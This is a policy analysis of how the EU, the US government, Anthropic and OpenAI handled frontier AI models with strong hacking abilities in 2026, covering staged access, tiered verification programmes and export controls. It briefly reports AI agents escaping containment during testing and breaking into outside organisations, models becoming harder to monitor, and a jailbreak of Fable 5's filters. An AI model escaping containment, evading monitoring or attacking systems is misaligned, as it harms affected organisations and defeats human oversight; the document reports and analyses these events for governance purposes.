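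Suppose the developer decides its filters are good enough for everybody and launches on time, but the AI Office reads the report and disagrees. The office would normally start with talks and a request for information, then consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating the model. If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could demand better safeguards or have the model withdrawn. A developer that refused would face a fine, though it could challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

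The Commission might be able to act sooner. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand risk-reduction measures, but not before it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Read literally, the article would let the Commission have the model withdrawn within days if the evidence was strong enough. The Commission would still have to show that this was necessary and proportionate, and its lawyers would probably want an evaluation first. The articles set no deadline for any of these steps.

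It is less clear that the Commission could stop the launch in advance. It may know about the model from the developer's notification, and its power to "restrict the making available on the market" could cover an order not to release it. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission's powers did not yet apply. A withdrawal would also apply only within the EU, so someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

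### The models of spring 2026 and the first requests

The first serious test of the rules came in April 2026, before the AI Office could compel access to models, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that such access would become mandatory in August. In the meantime, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which advises the Commission. Pisonero Hernández does not mention any access for the AI Office itself, so the office, which was responsible for judging the model, may have had to rely on what Anthropic told it.

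The Commission responded to AI models' new hacking abilities partly by helping defenders. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that AI can produce working attack code within minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts, and said the Commission had consulted member states, AI developers and the security industry. Helping defenders may well have been more useful than an investigation, but it did not depend on the AI Act.

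The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators had, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and only then risks a fine for not answering.

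The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. On 11 September a spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

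The Commission has since confirmed much of this. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

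Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act exempts testing. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so their argument is weaker for a model that customers were already using. If the lawyers are right, the rules have a serious gap, because a model can do a great deal of damage before it is released. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

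### Objections and replies

Developers complain about the cost of complying. Google signed the Code but warned that it and the Act could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The cost objection has some merit for small companies, but the systemic-risk rules rarely apply to them, and it is much weaker for a company that has spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. The larger developers were already running most of the required tests, so for them the rules mainly add paperwork, outside evaluators and the risk that trade secrets will leak.

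Both developers and safety campaigners complain that the rules are vague, but they want opposite remedies. Meta wanted fewer obligations and more certainty about what the law required. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies say about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Supporters of the Code can reply, correctly, that nobody knows how to write a precise threshold for these dangers and that fixed tests would soon be out of date. But vague rules leave the Commission in a weak position when a company calls a risk acceptable and the evidence is as ambiguous as it was for Claude Opus 4.

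Some also fear that Europeans will get new models late or not at all. Google launched Bard in the EU months after its American release in 2023, and Meta withheld some of its models there in 2024. Both cases had more to do with data protection than with the systemic-risk rules. If a model is dangerous, a delay may be what the rules are meant to produce. But a delay only in Europe keeps the model from European defenders while attackers elsewhere keep using it, which is a good reason to prefer staged access to outright withdrawal.

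The shortage of staff is the hardest objection to answer. When Virkkunen replied to Parliament, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The omnibus promises the office "adequate resources" but gives no figure. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run its evaluations, and the duty to supply information shifts some of the work to the companies. Even so, a few dozen officials would have to read every Model Report, identify any that were wrong and defend their judgement in court against some of the world's richest companies.

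## Claude Mythos Preview and access for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. This is the best-known case of staged access. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it, and the EU's AI Office would not have the power to restrict a dangerous model for another four months.

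### What the tests found

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers with very little human help, and could often build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

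The older tests had become too easy to measure this. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set taken from hacking competitions, in all ten attempts at each. In CyberGym, a harder test, the model is given a description of a known weakness in real open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and alter) and has to reproduce it. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 67 per cent.

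The gap was much wider when Anthropic tested whether the models could build exploits. It gave them 50 types of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn each into a working attack. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to Anthropic's figures, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The test left out several of Firefox's normal defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. But Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

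Outside testers tried Mythos Preview on simulated networks. It was the first model to complete one of their private simulations, and it also completed an attack on a simulated company network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The simulations had no security staff defending them. The testers concluded that the model could take over a small, poorly defended company network by itself, roughly the ability in the hypothetical case described earlier. Its results were still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit, so they may have underestimated it.

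### A decision outside the policy

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer covered hacking, took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. The timing does not show that one event caused the other.

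Anthropic concluded that the chance of catastrophe remained low for the risks the policy still covered. It thought the chance of a catastrophe involving new biological weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos Preview commercially.

Anthropic withheld a valuable product for a reason its rules had left out, which counts in favour of its judgement. But a threshold would have set out in advance what had to be in place before release, so the episode is also a reason not to rely on that judgement. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a public version of this class of model with filters on risky requests. The filters may have been good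 enough, but Anthropic had not committed to a standard that outsiders could check them against.

OpenAI's framework does include hacking. The company rated its specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" but not "Critical" before releasing it in August, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because the model reached critical hacking ability in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI still rates its own models, but outsiders can at least compare its decisions with a rule it wrote beforehand.

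### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

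Anthropic used automated classifiers to detect three kinds of activity: activity that is almost never legitimate, such as making computer worms; building exploits, which is sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm; and looking for flaws, which is usually harmless. The classifiers flagged these requests but did not block them, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to work freely. The arrangement therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners and on their protecting their accounts.

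In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, provided they met its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA also received access.

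Next, Anthropic gave more defenders the benefit of the model's output without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products, announced in August, that run the successor to Mythos Preview in the background. A customer might receive a suggested repair but could not ask the model for an exploit. This is a sensible way to reach a hospital without security researchers, although someone there still has to check and install the repair.

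In October Anthropic switched to three tiers of direct access, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Project Glasswing's members moved to the top tier. Applicants must prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps records of their use to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI had started earlier, in February 2026, with Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would open the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In May it launched Daybreak, which now includes the access programme.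 CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes the company as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Anthropic had withheld a whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold its general models to everyone with filters, which it relaxed for users it had vetted. OpenAI's approach reaches far more defenders, but it works only if the filters hold against everyone else.

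Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from some general models, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95 per cent of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its filters on and only 2 per cent through Blue, because its training still made it refuse nearly all of them. The riskiest help stayed in the Red tier, which individuals cannot normally join. OpenAI has since kept the standard safeguards on its strongest general models for Blue users too.

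| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity check; no default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk test attacks | US government helps review applications; up to 25 users |
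| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Identity check; hardware security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Separate approval and stronger checks |

The companies started with different ideas of who should decide, but their programmes now look much alike.

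### What a head start is worth

As an invented example, suppose that a piece of software has 1,000 serious flaws and its owners repair 50 a week. If attackers gain the same ability as the defenders after 8 weeks, 600 flaws will still be open. If it takes them 20 weeks, none will be. Until the total reaches zero, the number of open flaws is

F − r × t

where F is the number of flaws at the start, r the number repaired each week and t the length of the head start in weeks. Doubling r helps as much as doubling t. At 100 repairs a week, only 200 flaws would be open after 8 weeks. A developer has limited control over t, because a rival can end the head start by releasing a similar model, so it may achieve more by paying for repairs than by extending the restriction.

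Real defenders have a harder job because they must find flaws before they can repair them, and users must then install the repairs. An attacker may need only one missed flaw. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, told CyberScoop that the damage from a break-in depends less on how fast defenders find a flaw than on how far the intruder can move once inside.

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans with Mythos Preview and its other models. Alan Coopersmith's email *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

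| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Anthropic's models had also identified 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed that 94 per cent of those reviewed were real.

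The totals probably make the repair effort look somewhat worse than it is, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports sent to them without an outside check may be false alarms. But the trend is clear, and many projects have too few people to write the repairs. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. A study cited in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects it examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

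Large companies can move faster because they repair their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although the update gives no total for those the partners had repaired.

The head start over open-weight models lasted about five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. By then, it had led to far more reports of flaws in open-source software than repairs. The big partners probably gained more than open-source projects did. An attacker with GLM-5.3 still has to find the same flaws, since Anthropic normally keeps the details secret until maintainers have had time to fix them. But VulnCheck, a security company, expects other researchers to find many of them independently and worries that attackers will too.

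Both AI companies have since put money into repairs. In August, Anthropic set up a fund offering $35 million of free use to groups securing open-source software. OpenAI's scheme, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to check reports and proposed repairs before they reach the maintainers. Its first five-day effort added dozens of repairs. Funding repairs seems a better use of money than finding more flaws, at least until the backlog stops growing.

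### Objections to Project Glasswing

Many of the complaints are about who decides which organisations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. A company that answers to its shareholders was deciding which banks and power companies could use the best available defence. Anthropic had to choose somebody, though, and no public body was ready to make the choice. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over this kind of work. Its published entry requirements are an improvement on lobbying, and the US government now helps review applications for the top tier, which adds some public oversight, though only from one country.

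The arrangement also benefits the companies commercially. Axios called it the "best of both worlds", because they can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals while selling them to vetted customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to the model through their cloud services. Security firms with early access could build products their competitors could not match. Anthropic did give up general sales of its best model for two months and offered a lot of free use. But it also gained publicity and customers, so Glasswing is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution brought no commercial benefit.

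Smaller and foreign defenders have a stronger complaint. All the launch partners Anthropic named were American. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names only countries friendly to the United States. When about 200 organisations had such tools, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them. A repair to shared software such as Linux or Firefox protects everyone who installs it, including organisations outside Glasswing, and this is the usual reply to the complaint. But such repairs don't help a clinic with software it wrote itself or a network it set up badly. Since October, small organisations and independent researchers have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, which has a target of two days for a decision.

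Some experts doubted that the model was unusually dangerous. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Willison accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity but thought the caution was justified here. He cited maintainers of Linux and the data-transfer tool curl, who said that AI-generated reports had recently changed from mostly rubbish to mostly real. He also confirmed that the code repaired in OpenBSD was 27 years old.

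Schneier had a point about finding flaws. By June, OpenAI was reporting a CyberGym score of 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, which ordinary business customers could already use, against 83 for Mythos Preview. The case for restricting Mythos Preview is stronger for building exploits. It was far better at this than Anthropic's earlier models and, according to Anthropic, led two new academic tests in May. The outside testers' results also support that case.

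Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so others can later check that it has not changed the details. However, VulnCheck examined the records and found that Anthropic's headline figure was 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed list showed only 202. Other people had also fixed some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

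### A proposal for public access tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should set three tiers of access instead of leaving the choice to developers. The first tier would contain small models for learning, which anyone could download. Researchers and businesses would use the second, with stricter identity checks for more capable models. The third would contain models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, the operator would record all use, and nobody could publish the weights.

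The public body would judge each system by its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicated. Mythos Preview's hacking ability alone would therefore put it in the third tier, regardless of what the developer's policy left out.

The rule is simple but would restrict many systems. A system authorised to act for its user over long periods would move towards the third tier even if it were poor at hacking, and many coding assistants now work that way. Good safeguards could ease the conditions within a tier but could not move a highly capable model into a lower one. Anthropic and OpenAI instead offer the same model with different safeguards to different users, which lets an ordinary business use a strong model without getting help to build exploits. A public body could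 also set tiers like these, and it would not profit from its decisions. But it would need enough skilled staff to test the safeguards, and the EU's AI Office is already short of such staff.

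## The US executive order of June 2026 and its voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test their models most capable of hacking before release. Developers can decline, the tests are classified, and the White House has not published the rules for taking part. A month earlier, alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview, the administration had been considering something much closer to licensing.

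### Testing agreements and talk of approval

The US government already had a testing centre, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST did not claim any power to delay a release.

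CAISI is small for this task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Training GPT-4, a 2023 model, is estimated to have cost about eight times CAISI's annual budget. The centre also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, got the job in April and lost it after four days. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that unnamed officials complained nobody had told them about the appointment. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

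Meanwhile, officials were discussing stricter measures. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to make the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that an order might require future models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA, the American drug regulator, can refuse to approve a medicine, so such an order would have created a form of licensing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's comments inside the administration. By 20 May, the draft order described in Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) was voluntary.

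### Why Trump called off the May signing

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of leading AI executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

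Most accounts attribute the cancellation to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, who raised objections with the president shortly before the planned signing. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that until the night before, officials had believed Sacks supported the order. Accounts conflict over whether Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke to the White House before the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* both reported that they did, while Musk and Meta said the conversations with Trump came afterwards. The industry was divided over the order, which OpenAI supported, according to Semafor.

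Sacks had argued that approval before release was unnecessary because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. That was true in May, but it would remain true only if every developer kept withholding them, and Anthropic released a filtered public version less than three weeks later. Sacks also feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory, which was reasonable because officials had discussed compulsory testing that same month. An industry source raised more practical concerns with Axios, asking why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws, and whether giving the government a model for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

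Trump's supporters were divided as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign the order. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

### What changed before 2 June

Trump signed the final version in private. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs in only two notable ways from the leaked May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full. The final version would let the government have a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14. It would also have agencies consult the Commerce Secretary instead of going directly to the head of NIST.

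The May draft that Trump refused to sign was already voluntary and already contained a clause ruling out licensing, worded exactly as in the final order. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that Sacks had secured the voluntary terms and the shorter window, and that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for the clause. Any influence they had on the voluntary terms or the clause therefore came before Trump refused to sign. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, gives a better summary in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He says that Sacks delayed the order and that Trump then signed "practically the same document".

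### How the review works

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary.

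A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules meant to protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although some news reports said they come before the public launch.

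This part of the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its separate agreements.

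The length of the window matters a lot to a developer with a launch date. In the hypothetical case described earlier, a developer learns six weeks before launch that its model can take over a company network. If the NSA designates the model immediately and the government uses its full 30 days, trusted partners get 12 days with it before the public does. The window also affects how many models the government must test at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. The last column below assumes that pace, and that all six qualify.

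| Length of government access | Time left for trusted partners | Average number of models under review |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (companies' reported request) | 28 days | About 1 |
| 30 days (signed order) | 12 days | 2 |
| 90 days (May draft) | None, unless the developer delays the launch by more than 48 days | 6 |

CAISI would have found it difficult to review six models at once on its budget, so there was a practical as well as a commercial case for a shorter window. But 12 days is very little time for a power company to find and repair flaws.

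### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would share the work of finding software flaws, confirm that they are real, and coordinate repairs. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the White House launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The administration said it was already receiving reports and setting priorities for repairs, CyberScoop (2026) reported.

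Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The lack of detail on data protection is worrying because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. That would help maintainers with a long backlog, though it would not give them more people to write the repairs.

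### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the finished framework with invitees including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained.

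The order classifies the tests but not the framework, and it does not require the White House to publish the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore do not know how the government chooses trusted partners, or whether a foreign government can be one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply.

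Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) notes that the decision not to release the framework came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. Those admissions gave the public more reason to want to inspect the review that the White House was asking them to trust.

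### CAISI stops publishing and moves closer to the president

CAISI might have provided some of the missing information. But a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Despite the pause, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

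In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

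Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Supporters of the move think working closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. But four months before the reported move, officials had told the centre to stop publishing, which suggests it already had little independence. Its work also became more important in September, when the White House asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord.

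### Arguments over secret tests and voluntary terms

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published tests would show attackers which techniques American agencies fear most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. The NSA may also want to use flaws and attack methods that are not public. These reasons apply much less to the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, access and the choice of partners.

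Voluntary terms let the government begin within two months, without waiting for Congress. Some companies were cooperating before the framework was finished. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* notes that companies already had agreements with CAISI, and argues that the order mostly extends existing practice to more agencies and may not change what developers do.

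Before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that they preferred a voluntary review to officials getting access privately, on terms that change from case to case. They accepted that a voluntary review could slow releases and let officials favour some firms as trusted partners. Their argument for a settled process is persuasive, but it is weaker when only the participants can read about that process.

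Secrecy also makes the government's decisions hard to contest. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for answering a developer, and commits the government to sharing assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer would have limited ability to challenge a designation. This matters because developers may be unable to decline without consequences. The firm adds that a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls, and the order's clause against licensing does not mention those. A developer that volunteers its model may therefore be giving the government the evidence it needs to restrict that model. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that officials could use the review to extract concessions or widen its scope without telling the public.

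People outside the process have even less information. They would have no test results to show that the NSA had missed a dangerous ability, or that the White House had ignored one to help a favoured company. CSIS is also uneasy that the order requires agencies to consult the White House chief of staff, which it sees as putting political judgement ahead of technical expertise. The EU's AI Office also reads developers' safety reports in private, but the rules it applies are public.

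Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two people who welcomed the order, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and ARI president Brad Carson, immediately called for mandatory review. A voluntary process reaches only the developers willing to take part, and careless developers have the most reason to stay out. However, the administration already had other ways to restrict a model. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, which ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

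## The government's restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Three days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on hacking and biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few of the selected defenders in Project Glasswing. The Commerce Department's order kept Fable 5 off the market until 1 July. By then, OpenAI had also agreed to a White House request to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6.

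### From the launch to the return of Fable 5

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers to look for ways past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that together they spent thousands of hours on this. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

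Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak. The administration says it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

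More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

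The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known customers more than it trusted Anthropic's filters.

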